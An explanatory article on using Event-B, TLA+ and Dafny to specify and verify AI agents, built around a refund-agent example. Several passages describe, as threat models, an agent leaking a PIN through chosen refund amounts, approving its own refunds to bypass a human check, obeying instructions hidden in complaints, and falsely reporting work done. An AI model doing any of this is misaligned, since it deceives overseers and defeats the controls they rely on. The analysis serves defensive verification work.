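# Event-B and other formal methods for specifying and verifying AI-driven agents

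## What Event-B is and what an AI-driven agent is

Event-B is a formal method, a way of describing a system in mathematics precisely enough to prove things about it. An engineer writes a model of the system, states rules that the system must never break, and proves that no sequence of steps in the model breaks them. Railway companies and their suppliers have been the main users of Event-B and its parent, the B-Method. Makers of smart cards, cars and military vehicles have tried them too.

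An AI-driven agent is a program in which a learned model repeatedly chooses the next action and software carries it out. The model is often a language model, but it can also be a neural network that steers a vehicle. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such agents edit code, send messages and move money. The people who deploy them want to write down what the agent may do (a specification) and have some assurance that it will do nothing else. Engineers already get that kind of assurance about train control software. Whether they can get it about an agent depends a good deal on which part of the agent the proof covers.

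### The agent loop

A language model produces text and executes nothing. Software around the model does the executing, in a loop that Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers, breaks into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name and a schema, which describes the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs: "send payment", say, with an amount and a recipient.
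3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without asking for a tool, because it has an answer, has refused or has hit a length limit.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex appends every tool call and result to the prompt, which the model uses to choose its next action. The prompt keeps growing, and one user request can trigger hundreds of calls. Because models can accept only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. The prompt can therefore differ from the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results in one run. If a rule depends on something early in the run,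 such as the user's approval of a payment, the software that enforces the rule should check the trace for it.

Between steps 2 and 3, the application holds a request that it has not yet carried out. This is the natural place for a check, since a tool call has a name and typed inputs that a program can compare with a rule. But for web search and some other tools, Anthropic's servers run the loop, and several searches may finish before the developer's application receives anything to check. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox (the restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can touch) covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that come from MCP servers, which are separate programs offering tools over a shared protocol, have to enforce their own limits, and those servers can change their list of tools during a conversation. A claim that the agent can only do certain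 things is therefore a claim about the application, the provider's servers, the sandbox and the MCP servers together.

### Testing and proof

People usually check whether an agent behaves as intended by running it and watching what it does, but a single run is weak evidence because agents vary from one run to the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. For roughly four tasks in ten, then, a tester who ran the agent once could have seen either a success or a failure. The steps an agent takes also vary between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this variation separately from variation in outcomes, partly because an agent that takes a different path each time is harder to audit for compliance.

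*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) recommends writing tests against an agent's tool calls rather than its final replies. In the paper's 1,140 traces, the replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the sequence of tool calls was identical. Correctness was 90.2% in conditions where the agent chose its tools consistently and 61.2% in the rest. Variation in the inputs to the tools did not predict failure, and the paper calls it benign. That may be right for finishing a task, but it is wrong for deciding whether an action is permitted, because the input can be the amount of a payment.

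Formal verification covers every possible run of a model, rather than of the system itself. It can do this by induction. If a rule holds at the start and no single permitted step can break it, the rule holds after any number of steps, so there is no need to list the runs. If the model has a finite number of states, a program such as ProB, a tool for B and Event-B, can instead check every state for a violation. *Rodin* (Abrial, Butler and colleagues, 2009) compares a model to an architect's blueprint. Nobody can open a window in a blueprint, so the serious way to examine one is to reason about it.

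Testing runs the real agent, including any odd behaviour, but only a few times. A proof covers every run that a description of the agent allows, so its conclusions apply to the real agent only as far as that description is accurate.

### The parts of an Event-B model

An Event-B model consists of contexts and machines. A context defines fixed sets and constants and lists axioms, which are facts the modeller assumes about them. A machine has variables, which make up the state, and events, which change the variables. Each event has a guard, the condition that must be true before the event may occur, and an action, which gives variables new values. The machine also lists invariants, conditions that must be true in every reachable state.

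Hoang (2013), in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, uses a club that runs courses and may have only so many open at once. Lightly simplified, his first model reads:

```
CONTEXT
  set         CRS                      (all courses the club can offer)
  constant    m                        (the most that may be open at once)
  axioms      CRS is finite;  m > 0;  m ≤ card(CRS)

MACHINE
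  variable    crs                      (the courses now open)
  invariants  crs ⊆ CRS;  card(crs) ≤ m
  initially   crs = ∅

  OpenCourses    when   card(crs) ≠ m
                 then   crs becomes some larger set of at most m courses

  CloseCourses   any cs where  cs ⊆ crs  and  cs ≠ ∅
                 then   crs becomes crs without cs
```

`card` means the number of elements in a set. The limit holds at the start because no course is open. Opening courses cannot break it because the action allows only sets of at most *m* courses, and closing courses reduces the number, so the limit always holds. Rodin, the main Event-B tool, turns each of these arguments into a logical formula (a proof obligation) and tries to prove it.

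Two features of the notation suit agents well. A guard permits an event without compelling it, and when several guards hold at once, the model leaves open which event comes next. The word "any" leaves open the event's parameters in the same way, so *cs* may be any non-empty set of open courses. A modeller can therefore describe what an agent is allowed to do without a theory of what it will choose. For example, a model of an agent that pays invoices would omit the language model's reasons for paying. Its context would contain the approved recipients and a spending limit, and its machine would have a variable for the total spent so far. Its one interesting event would be a payment of any amount to any recipient, with a guard requiring the recipient to be on the list and the new total to stay within the limit.

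A failed proof can reveal a mistake in the model. Abrial and colleagues model people entering and leaving a building, with an invariant that nobody is inside and outside at once. Their first version of the "enter" event adds a person to the set of people inside but doesn't remove that person from the set outside. Rodin cannot prove that this event preserves the invariant, and the unproved formula shows the omission. A tester would have found the error only by thinking to check both sets. Real models usually start with less detail than the system they describe and add more by refinement, which requires a proof that each more detailed model does nothing the earlier one forbade.

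### Where Event-B came from

Jean-Raymond Abrial, a French computer scientist who died in 2025, devised the B-Method in the 1980s after earlier work on the specification language Z. According to the obituary in BCS-FACS's *FACS FACTS Issue 2025-2* (2025), he published the standard account of B in 1996 and that year gave a talk in Nantes on extending it to distributed systems, from which Event-B grew. He and a team at ETH Zurich built the Rodin tool between 2004 and 2009, and he published his Event-B textbook in 2010. Rodin is still active, and the *Event-B and Rodin Documentation Wiki* lists version 3.10 and a user workshop in May 2026.

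The most often cited success was achieved with B, not Event-B. The driverless Paris Métro line 14 opened in October 1998 with safety software developed in B. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that the software had over 110,000 lines of B, translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, and that nobody had found a bug in it after the proof was complete, in testing or in service. They work for ClearSy, the company behind the B tool Atelier B, so this is a supplier's account of its own product. The industry has kept buying B-based systems, though, and Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, puts the number of metro lines that use Alstom's B-based control system at around 100.

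Engineers used Event-B differently on New York's subway line 7 in 2012. According to Lecomte and colleagues, they used it to check the reasoning for why the whole signalling system was safe, including equipment and operating procedures as well as computers. They wrote separate models, each a page or two long, after finding that a single model of everything grew too large to manage and still lacked the details needed to decide whether the system was safe. Verifying an agent, with its AI model, tools, permissions and human approvals, looks more like this second use of Event-B than the first.

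### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort the rules in a specification into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, the invoice agent must never pay a recipient who is not on the approved list. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every invoice the user submits getting a payment or a refusal. Any rule of the "never" form counts as a safety property, whether or not anyone could get hurt.

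A finite trace can prove that an agent broke a safety property, for example by recording a forbidden payment, but it can't prove that the agent broke a liveness property, because a required payment might still come. An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property about its actions, so a specification made only of prohibitions does little to ensure that the agent is useful. Engineers often replace a liveness property with a deadline, such as "an answer within twenty tool calls", which is a safety property that software can check while the agent runs.

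Robotics offers examples of both. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) wrote requirements for several machines in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into logic. They required an inspection rover's battery to always stay above zero. They also required a robot arm that catches spent rocket stages to grasp its target, but specified no time, which FRET interprets as "eventually".

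Event-B is strongest on safety, because an invariant is a safety property. For liveness, the basic method has a more limited technique that Hoang calls convergence. The modeller picks a quantity that is always a non-negative whole number and proves that certain events reduce it every time they occur, so those events cannot go on forever. If each failed payment uses up one of a fixed number of retries, the agent cannot retry endlessly. This does not show that the invoice gets paid or refused, because the model could reach a state in which no event is possible. Ruling that out takes a separate proof.

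### Four things a proof can be about

If a company announces a proof that its invoice agent never exceeds its spending limit, the company could have proved any of four quite different theorems.

The claim could be about a model of the system. Event-B can prove that no sequence of events the model permits takes the total above the limit, but this proof doesn't establish whether the deployed program contains the model's guard.

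A theorem could concern the trained network itself, with its weights (the numbers set during training) held fixed. Such a theorem states that every input in a given range produces an output within another given range. This makes sense for a small network that turns speed and distance into a braking command. For a language model, it is much less clear what range of inputs would correspond to "any invoice, however strangely worded".

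A theorem could concern the network's output probabilities. A language model normally draws its reply at random from a distribution over possible texts, so the theorem might state that, for prompts of a given kind, the chance of a request above the limit is below one in ten thousand. That bound would still allow about ten violations over 100,000 such prompts.

The theorem could instead concern the ordinary software around the network. The code that receives each tool call compares the amount with the limit, and the proof shows that it does so correctly for every call the language model could make. Line 14 is an example of this kind of proof. For an agent, it is perhaps the most attractive of the four, because nobody needs to understand the network. But it assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the money, and deployed agents have reached systems that their developers never meant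 them to reach.

People easily confuse these, since "we verified the agent" is a fair description of each and "agent" can mean the network, the loop or the whole installation. Even for trains, Lecomte and colleagues warn that developing software with B does not by itself make a system safe. Somebody still has to consider how the hardware can fail and whether the specification was sound. The train engineers could, however, link the proof about the model to the proof about the software, because they translated their proved models into the code that runs on the line. Nobody derives the weights of a language model from a specification, so such a link can extend to the software on either side of the network but not to the network itself.

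## How permitted behaviour is specified and proved in Event-B

Suppose a shop lets an AI-driven agent issue refunds, up to a total of 500 a day. The language model reads each complaint, decides whether to pay and how much, and makes a tool call with the amount. An engineer who wants to prove that the agent cannot exceed the limit can model one day of its work with one variable and one event:

```
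MACHINE Refunds
  variable    paid                          (total refunded today)
  invariants  paid ∈ ℕ;  paid ≤ 500
  initially   paid = 0

  refund      any amount where  amount ≥ 1  and  paid + amount ≤ 500
              then   paid := paid + amount
```

ℕ is the set of whole numbers from zero up. The parameter *amount* is the number in the tool call, and the guard lets the event occur only if the new total would stay within the limit.

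### Proving the limit

For each event and each invariant, Rodin generates a proof obligation that the invariant, if it holds before the event, still holds afterwards. Here is the general form, as Hoang gives it, with the refund event's version underneath. The formulas to the left of ⊢ are assumptions, the formula to the right is the goal, and a prime marks a value after the event.

```
general   I(v),  G(x,v),  Q(x,v,v′)                               ⊢  I(v′)
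refund    paid ≤ 500,  paid + amount ≤ 500,  paid′ = paid + amount  ⊢  paid′ ≤ 500
```

In the general form, *v* stands for the variables, *x* for the event's parameters, I for the invariants, G for the guard and Q for the relation the action creates between old and new values. The proof of the refund version replaces paid′ in the goal with paid + amount. The goal becomes paid + amount ≤ 500, which is the guard. The total starts at 0, so by induction it never exceeds 500.

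Without the guard, the goal no longer follows from the remaining assumptions, paid ≤ 500 and paid′ = paid + amount. If paid is 450 and amount is 100, the new total is 550. ProB would report this as a run of two refunds, first 450 and then 100.

A proof can fail even when the event is correct. Suppose every refund were exactly 100 and the only guard were paid ≠ 500. The total would go up in hundreds and stop at 500, so no run could break the limit. But the proof obligation covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the machine never reaches. A total of 450 satisfies both the invariant and the guard, and another refund takes it to 550. To complete the proof, the engineer has to add an invariant that the total is a multiple of 100.

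On larger models, this checking finds mistakes that readers miss. In *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2015) modelled all 57 services in the main part of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems first published in 1996. The proofs exposed three errors in the standard and three places where it was incomplete.

### The language model as an arbitrary choice

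The obligation does not restrict where *amount* comes from, so the proof has to work for every value that satisfies the guard. In this arbitrary-choice model, the AI may pick any action of the permitted type, and the proof does not depend on how the AI was trained. Some verification languages have a "havoc" command for this, which gives a variable an arbitrary value.

The idea predates language models. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, explains that a program's logic can treat user input this way because a person is unpredictable and may act as an adversary. The same assumption suits an agent that reads messages from strangers. A single proof then covers both a model that obeys an instruction hidden in a complaint and any model the provider later substitutes.

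*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) similarly allows a car's AI controller any behaviour that satisfies the event's guard. In the shop's Event-B model, a refund of 600 never occurs because the guard excludes it. But a language model's training doesn't guarantee that it won't request one, so the real shop needs software that rejects the request.

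Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, distinguish two ways of handling a condition on an operation in the B-Method. The condition can be a precondition, which the caller must make sure is true; otherwise the specification guarantees nothing about the result. Alternatively, the operation can test the condition itself and do nothing when it is false. In one of their examples, an operation for reading files has the precondition that the file exists. A malicious developer's implementation is formally correct even though it responds to a request for a missing file by creating a new file, putting a secret in it and giving an outsider permission to read it.

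Jaeger and Hardin therefore recommend the built-in test for secure systems. The test is practically necessary for an agent, because the caller is a language model and nobody can guarantee that it will respect a precondition. The refund tool has to check the guard itself with an `if`.

### Adding detail by refinement

The real refund tool will probably store the money left rather than the money spent. The shop may also want a person to approve each order before the agent can refund it. The engineer puts both changes into a second, more detailed machine:

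```
MACHINE Refunds2  refines Refunds
  variables   remaining, approved
  invariants  remaining ∈ ℕ;  approved ⊆ ORDERS
              paid = 500 − remaining                  (gluing invariant)
  initially   remaining = 500;  approved = ∅

  approve     (new event, for a human)
              any o where  o ∈ ORDERS  and  o ∉ approved
              then   approved := approved ∪ {o}

  refund      (refines refund)
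              any order, amount where  order ∈ approved
                                and    amount ≥ 1  and  amount ≤ remaining
              then   remaining := remaining − amount
```

ORDERS is a finite set of orders, declared in the model's context. In the detailed machine, *paid* is no longer a state variable and appears only in the gluing invariant, the formula that relates the states of the two machines. For example, whenever the detailed machine has 120 remaining, *paid* is 380 in the abstract machine.

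To show that the second machine refines the first, the engineer must match each of the second machine's steps with a step that the abstract machine allows. The table gives the obligations, slightly simplified from Hoang's versions because the detailed refund event keeps the parameter *amount*. *w* stands for the new variables, J for the new invariants (including the gluing invariant), H for the new guard and R for the new action. W is a witness, the engineer's statement of the value the missing variable would have had after the event. Here the witness is paid′ = 500 − remaining′.

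| Obligation | General form | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard strengthening | I(v), J(v,w), H(x,w) ⊢ G(x,v) | paid = 500 − remaining, amount ≤ remaining ⊢ paid + amount ≤ 500 |
| Action simulation | I(v), J(v,w), H(x,w), R(x,w,w′), W(v′,w′) ⊢ Q(x,v,v′) | paid = 500 − remaining, remaining′ = remaining − amount, paid′ = 500 − remaining′ ⊢ paid′ = paid + amount |
| Invariant preservation | I(v), J(v,w), H(x,w), R(x,w,w′), W(v′,w′) ⊢ J(v′,w′) | amount ≤ remaining, remaining′ = remaining − amount ⊢ remaining′ ≥ 0 |
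| New event refines "do nothing" | I(v), J(v,w), H(x,w), R(x,w,w′) ⊢ J(v,w′) | paid = 500 − remaining, remaining′ = remaining ⊢ paid = 500 − remaining′ |

Guard strengthening means that the detailed event can occur only when the abstract one could. Here paid + amount equals 500 − remaining + amount, which is at most 500 because amount is at most remaining. The proof does not use the approval condition. Extra conditions are always acceptable because they only restrict when the event can occur.

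Action simulation means that the two events have matching effects. After the refund, paid′ is 500 − (remaining − amount), which equals (500 − remaining) + amount, or paid + amount, as the abstract event requires. The gluing invariant holds after the refund because the witness gives paid′ the value that the invariant requires. The rest of invariant preservation holds because the refund subtracts at most *remaining*, so the result cannot be negative.

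The abstract machine has no `approve` event. Event-B permits new events as long as they refine an implicit event that does nothing, so they must leave the abstract variables unchanged. Approving an order doesn't change *remaining*, so the gluing invariant still holds with the old value of *paid*. Suppose a developer adds an event that raises *remaining* by 200 as a goodwill allowance. With 400 paid and 100 remaining, the event would leave 300 remaining, which corresponds to 200 paid. But *paid* is still 400, so the proof fails. To add the allowance, the developer has to change the abstract model, which states the limit explicitly.

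Once these obligations are proved, the limit also holds for the detailed machine without a separate proof. The arithmetic is easy for automatic provers. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) generates the same kinds of obligation from models written in Python and sends them to the Z3 solver. It handled five small algorithms, including binary search and integer square root.

### Agents that do nothing, or never finish

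Like any safety property, the limit allows an agent that never acts, and refinement does not rule such an agent out. If the engineer changes the guard of the detailed refund event to "false", the refund tool can never issue a refund, but it is still a correct refinement of a working tool. Guard strengthening is trivial to prove in this case because anything follows from a false assumption.

This can happen by accident. Jaeger and Hardin mention a well-known B specification of a database of people in which nobody can add an entry, because each new person must have a father and a mother already in the database, which starts empty. The refund model would have the same fault if the `approve` event required an earlier refund.

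Event-B has an optional obligation, deadlock freedom, that catches some of these cases. It says that in every state satisfying the invariants, at least one event is possible:

```
I(v)  ⊢  (∃x₁ · G₁(x₁,v))  ∨  …  ∨  (∃xₙ · Gₙ(xₙ,v))
```

The abstract refund machine fails this test because no refund of 1 or more can pass the guard once *paid* reaches 500. That is the intended ending for a model of a single day. The more useful test for the second machine is relative deadlock freedom, which requires only that it can continue whenever the abstract machine can. The second machine passes because, while money remains, either some order has approval and the agent can refund 1, or no order has approval and a human can approve one. If the shop removed the `approve` event, the machine would fail the test in the initial state.

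A machine can also keep running without making progress. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014) describes a lift with two events, going to the top floor and going to the ground. In the abstract model, a trip to the top always leads eventually to a trip to the ground. A refinement adds doors, and the lift can now stay at the top for ever, opening and closing them, or stop for good with them open. The ordinary refinement obligations allow both behaviours.

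To exclude the endless doors, the engineer proves that the new events are convergent, in the sense introduced earlier. The quantity that they reduce is the variant, which can be a number or a finite set:

```
number    I(v),  G(x,v),  Q(x,v,v′)  ⊢  V(v′) < V(v)        with V(v) ∈ ℕ
set       I(v),  G(x,v),  Q(x,v,v′)  ⊢  V(v′) ⊂ V(v)        with V(v) finite
```

If the proof has to wait for a later refinement, the engineer can mark an event as anticipated, which for now requires only that it not increase the variant. For `approve`, a suitable variant is the set of orders without approval. Each approval removes one order from this finite set, so approvals cannot go on for ever. Together with relative deadlock freedom, this shows that while money remains, a run that keeps going must eventually include a refund. Schneider and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for chains of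 refinements.

The phrase "a run that keeps going" is safe to rely on only if the agent eventually acts when it can. An event being possible means only that the refund tool is ready, and the language model can still answer every complaint with an apology and never call the tool. Even if it does issue refunds, the result does not guarantee one to any particular customer. Liveness proofs usually deal with this by assuming fairness, for instance that an event which stays possible will eventually occur. *Proof obligations for specification and refinement of liveness properties under weak fairness* works out the rules for B. Fairness is a reasonable assumption about a scheduler that takes tasks in turn, but nothing justifies it for a component that the Event-B model treats as free to choose anything. A shop that wants every complaint answered would do better to rely on ordinary software, such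 as a timer that passes a complaint to a person after an hour.

The tools also support liveness less well than safety. Hoang and Abrial proposed extra obligations for liveness in 2011, but these never became part of standard Event-B or Rodin, according to *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor, 2025). Stock and colleagues instead extended ProB to compare two machines state by state. The check ensures that every sequence of events in the abstract machine has a counterpart in the detailed one and that new events cannot loop for ever, so it would reject the refund tool that never works.

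Stock and colleagues tried the check on existing models and quickly found problems. In a model of railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes, a new event could repeat endlessly without changing anything. The abstract version also allowed combinations of routes that the detailed version ruled out. In a model of a dialysis machine, an event for setting the patient's readings could repeat forever. Checking the corrected models took about one second for the interlocking and four for the dialysis machine. The check works only on finite models, and they chose examples that they knew ProB could explore completely.

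### Why refinement can leak secrets

Refinement carries invariants from one model to the next, but it may not carry confidentiality. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, give an example that fits on two lines. Let *secret* be either 0 or 1:

```
specification   reply := 0  or  reply := 1      (free choice, ignoring secret)
refinement      reply := secret
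```

The specification allows either number as the reply. The secret is one of those numbers, so action simulation holds for a program that prints it, even though the original program revealed nothing about the secret.

Secrecy depends on how a program's possible runs compare with each other. A reply of 1 by itself doesn't reveal a leak in either program. To see that the second program leaks, you have to compare its reply with the one it would have given if the secret had been different. Refinement doesn't make this comparison, because it only checks that each run of the new program is one the old program could have produced.

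Jaeger and Hardin show how an attacker could exploit this in a login system. The specification has an operation that lists the user accounts in any order. A malicious developer makes it return the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a given guess in sort order, and in descending order otherwise. An outsider can then narrow down the password by changing the guess and requesting the list again, even though every reply is a correct list of accounts.

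Researchers call this the refinement paradox. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the observation to Jacob's 1989 work. McIver and Morgan object that there is no paradox, because refinement preserves only some properties. It doesn't preserve speed either. Their objection seems right, but the name is a useful warning to anyone who has heard that a refinement "keeps all the properties" of the original.

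One remedy, which Morgan proposes in *The Shadow Knows*, is a stricter kind of refinement in which an implementation may never give an adversary more access to hidden information than its specification did. Hoang and McIver built this into Rodin and tried it on small examples. Sun and colleagues instead follow the approach used for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and reject any specification with a free choice whose outcome an observer can see. The program that picks 0 or 1 at random is therefore rejected before anyone can refine it into something less secure.

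That rule is a poor fit for language-model agents, because the arbitrary-choice model consists of such a free choice. The refund proof allows every amount within the limit, including amounts chosen to carry a message. An agent that has read a customer's PIN, 4719, could send it to an accomplice as refunds of 4, 7, 1 and 9. The total is 21, far below the limit, and every obligation in the table still holds. An engineer who knows nothing about how the model chooses should assume that it can leak anything it has read through any choice left to it, so the practical answer is to keep the PIN away from the agent.

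A refusal can also leak information. Sun and colleagues found that in ARINC 653, sending a message reveals to the sender whether the receiver's queue is full. A receiver that is not supposed to send anything back can therefore still signal the sender by emptying the queue or leaving it full. Their fix is to discard messages silently when the queue is full, which protects the secret but loses messages. Similarly, a refund agent that tells a customer "only 30 left today" reveals how much other customers have received, and a vaguer refusal would reveal less but be less helpful.

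### TLA+ and Dafny

Event-B is not the only notation in which an engineer could write the refund example. TLA+, designed by Leslie Lamport, describes a system with logical formulas over its states and steps. The refund event becomes a single formula that combines guard and action:

```
amount ≥ 1  ∧  paid + amount ≤ 500  ∧  paid′ = paid + amount
```

To prove the refinement in TLA+, the engineer shows that the detailed specification implies the abstract one after replacing *paid* with 500 − remaining. TLA+ specifications normally allow steps in which nothing visible changes, so `approve` needs no special rule. The bigger difference is in liveness, because a TLA+ specification can include fairness conditions that a refinement must also satisfy. If the abstract specification said that possible refunds must eventually occur, a tool that never paid would fail. Many users never write a proof and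 rely on a model checker, which searches states as ProB does.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the refund tool as ordinary code and states that *paid* is at most 500 before and after each call, and the verifier tries to prove it. This makes the proof apply more directly to the running program, and researchers have used Dafny to verify an agent framework. However, Dafny also has preconditions, and if the limit is one of them, unverified code that passes on the language model's request can ignore it. Event-B seems better for working out how people, software and the agent should fit together before the code exists, but Dafny is probably more direct for a twenty-line refund tool. Like Event-B, both alternatives can leave a result to the implementer's choice, so they still allow the secret-leaking refinement.

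### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that the total stays within 500 in every run of the model. The shop's bank account is equally safe only if *remaining* matches what the bank has actually paid out and, as with the invoice agent, there is no other route to the money. If the tool leaves out the condition that amounts are at least 1, the agent can request a "refund" of −300. The recorded total then drops by 300, which allows more refunds even though the bank may have collected nothing.

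Event-B also assumes, as Zhao and colleagues point out, that each event takes no time and that no two events occur at once. Real software often checks the balance first and pays a moment later, so two simultaneous refunds can both pass the check. The B-Method similarly requires an invariant to hold only before and after an operation, not during it. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock with the invariant that its two doors are never both open. They then refine the operation for opening one door so that it also opens the other, waits, and locks it again. The method accepts this refinement, even though the operation endangers anyone inside the airlock while it runs.

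The model's axioms have to be consistent, because if two of them contradict each other, every obligation becomes provable, including false ones. Jaeger and Hardin wrote deliberately absurd B specifications, one with a variable equal to both 0 and 1, and noted that most B tools would report them as fully proved. Writing an implementation would expose the contradiction, because nobody can supply such a value. A team that stops at the model does not get this check, so it should at least use ProB to find concrete values that satisfy the axioms.

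The proof also doesn't establish that a human controls `approve`. Event-B doesn't record who or what causes an event, so "for a human" is only a comment in the model. If the agent opens the approval page and clicks the button itself, the run still fits the model, even though no human has approved anything. The shop has to use separate accounts or permissions to ensure that only a human can approve.

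The specification may leave out something the shop cares about. In the refund example, an order stays in *approved* after the agent refunds it. The agent can therefore refund order 17 five times, as long as the total stays within 500, and every obligation above is still true. An engineer stepping through runs in ProB might well see order 17 refunded twice, but would still have to recognise it as a mistake. The engineer could fix this by recording which orders have been refunded.

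## Published Event-B and B models of agents and learned controllers

The refund machine has one interesting event and a limit that anyone can check by reading. Researchers have published much larger Event-B models of agents since at least 2008. Some have no learned component and either leave the agent's decisions unspecified or write its goals or rules into the model. Others include a trained classifier or driving controller and prove properties of the software around it. None of the learned components is a language model, so engineers who build tool-calling agents have to judge how much of this work applies to their systems.

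### Agents that negotiate by message

Ball's (2008) doctoral thesis, *An Incremental Process for the Development of Multi-Agent Systems in Event-B*, models two standard protocols for messages between software agents. In the Query-If protocol, one agent asks another whether a statement is true. The other agent refuses or accepts the request, and if it accepts, it then sends an answer or reports a failure. In the Contract Net protocol, an initiator broadcasts a task, other agents bid for it, and the initiator accepts some bids and rejects the rest.

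The abstract Query-If machine records each conversation in up to two of three sets:

```
completed ⊆ queried;   refused ⊆ queried;   completed ∩ refused = ∅
```

These invariants fix the order of events. No conversation can be complete before somebody has asked a question, and none can be both complete and refused. Five refinements then add detail:

1. Completion becomes an acceptance followed by an answer or a failure, with the gluing invariant completed = informed ∪ failed.
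2. Each message gets separate events for sending and receiving.
3. The messages themselves appear, with a sender, a receiver and a conversation.
4. A single store of typed messages replaces the separate sets.
5. The model splits into an initiator, a participant and the messaging software between them, which engineers can go on to develop separately.

Ball checked the models with Rodin and B4Free, a tool for B. Ball had to revise the abstract Contract Net model during refinement. Its `select` event could at first occur only once in a conversation, but the next refinement replaced it with one event for accepting bids and another for rejecting them, and both had to refine `select`. Ball therefore weakened the abstract guard so that `select` could occur more than once.

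The thesis also contains reusable patterns for five situations: a participant stops responding, refuses, fails at the task or receives a message it can't interpret, or the initiator cancels. In the timeout pattern, the initiator automatically rejects any bid that arrives after a deadline, and the conversation can end in failure if no bid came in time. Ball does not prove liveness, so the model permits the deadline event but doesn't guarantee that it occurs.

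As in the refund example, the model leaves out the agents' reasoning. It also leaves out their work, so when a participant reports that it has finished a task, the model records only the message. A participant that did no work and reported success would satisfy every invariant. Likewise, an answer in Query-If can be "true" or "false" whatever the facts are. To rule out false reports, an engineer would need to add a variable for the work itself and get its value from a source other than the reporting agent.

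### An agent with goals

*A Refinement Framework for Autonomous Agents*, by Li and Smith, puts an agent's goals into its specification. Designers usually know these goals, but a specification that leaves the agent's choices open omits them. The framework uses an extended version of Object-Z, a relative of the Z language, and takes its refinement rules largely from Event-B. An agent has a prioritised list of goals, each written in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually" about a run. The agent must make choices that could still lead to its first goal. If none could, it turns to the next goal. When it can no longer reach any goal, it may take any available action, which Li and Smith call unmotivated behaviour.

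Their example is an agent that chooses a car's route, with the goal that the journey time never increases. Suppose the current route takes 40 minutes, and then the navigator reports 50 minutes for that route and 45 for the only alternative. Neither route meets the goal, so the agent's behaviour from then on is unmotivated. A designer can narrow down that behaviour by adding a second goal, to take the fastest available route.

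Adding a goal to an agent is always a refinement, because it only removes runs. The trouble starts when a designer refines the agent underneath the goal. Suppose M₁ can do either *s*, which reaches the goal, or *t*, which does not, and M₂ can do only *t*:

```
without the goal    M₁ allows {s, t}     M₂ allows {t}      M₂ refines M₁
with the goal       M₁ allows {s}        M₂ allows {t}      M₂ does not refine M₁
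```

The goal removes *t* from M₁ because the agent could have done *s* instead. In M₂ nothing better is available, so *t* stays. In the shop, *s* might be refunding a valid complaint and *t* closing it unread. Changing the refund tool's guard to "false" was a correct refinement in ordinary Event-B. Here it makes the goal unreachable, so closing complaints unread, which the goal had ruled out, becomes acceptable.

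Li and Smith therefore add an obligation. Let lost(r, i) mean that at point *i* of run *r*, circumstances have left the agent no choice that could lead to its goal. For every run *t* of the detailed agent, every corresponding run *s* of the abstract one, and every point *i*:

```
lost(t, i)  ⇒  lost(s, i)
```

The detailed agent may give up only where the abstract agent would also have had to give up. This condition would reject the disabled refund tool. It is harder to check than the obligations of ordinary refinement, which compare one step at a time, because whether a goal is lost depends on every way the run could continue. Li and Smith suggest three kinds of change that satisfy it: accepting a wider range of inputs, choosing better among existing options, and adding goals for situations where the current ones fail.

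The theory assumes that the agent pursues its goals whenever it can. A programmer can ensure this in a route planner by having it search for a suitable path. Writing a goal in a language model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it, so the arbitrary-choice model remains the safer assumption for such agents.

### Trust and readable rules

In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust another agent with a task. For example, a delivery vehicle that has never failed may have a low battery today. Their abstract machine lets an agent trust a group of others with a task if the group is able to do it. The first refinement adds that the agent must know the others' abilities, and the second that the others must have committed to the task.

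The paper states two invariants: no agent trusts itself with a task, and for every agent and task there is some group that the agent can trust. Rodin automatically proved the two obligations that the paper names, which require the event for forming trust to preserve these invariants.

Those proofs don't show that the event does anything. In the published formulas, commitments exist only for trust relationships that are already in place, but the event that forms a relationship requires a commitment first. Taken literally, the formulas let the event "add" only relationships that already exist. Such an event changes nothing, so it preserves every invariant. The paper prints only part of the model, so the full version may not have this problem. Stepping through the event in ProB would quickly show whether it can add a new relationship.

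The model also takes ability and commitment as given. For a vehicle, a battery sensor could supply some of that information. A language-model agent's statement that it can do a job is not independent evidence, because it comes from the component whose ability is in question.

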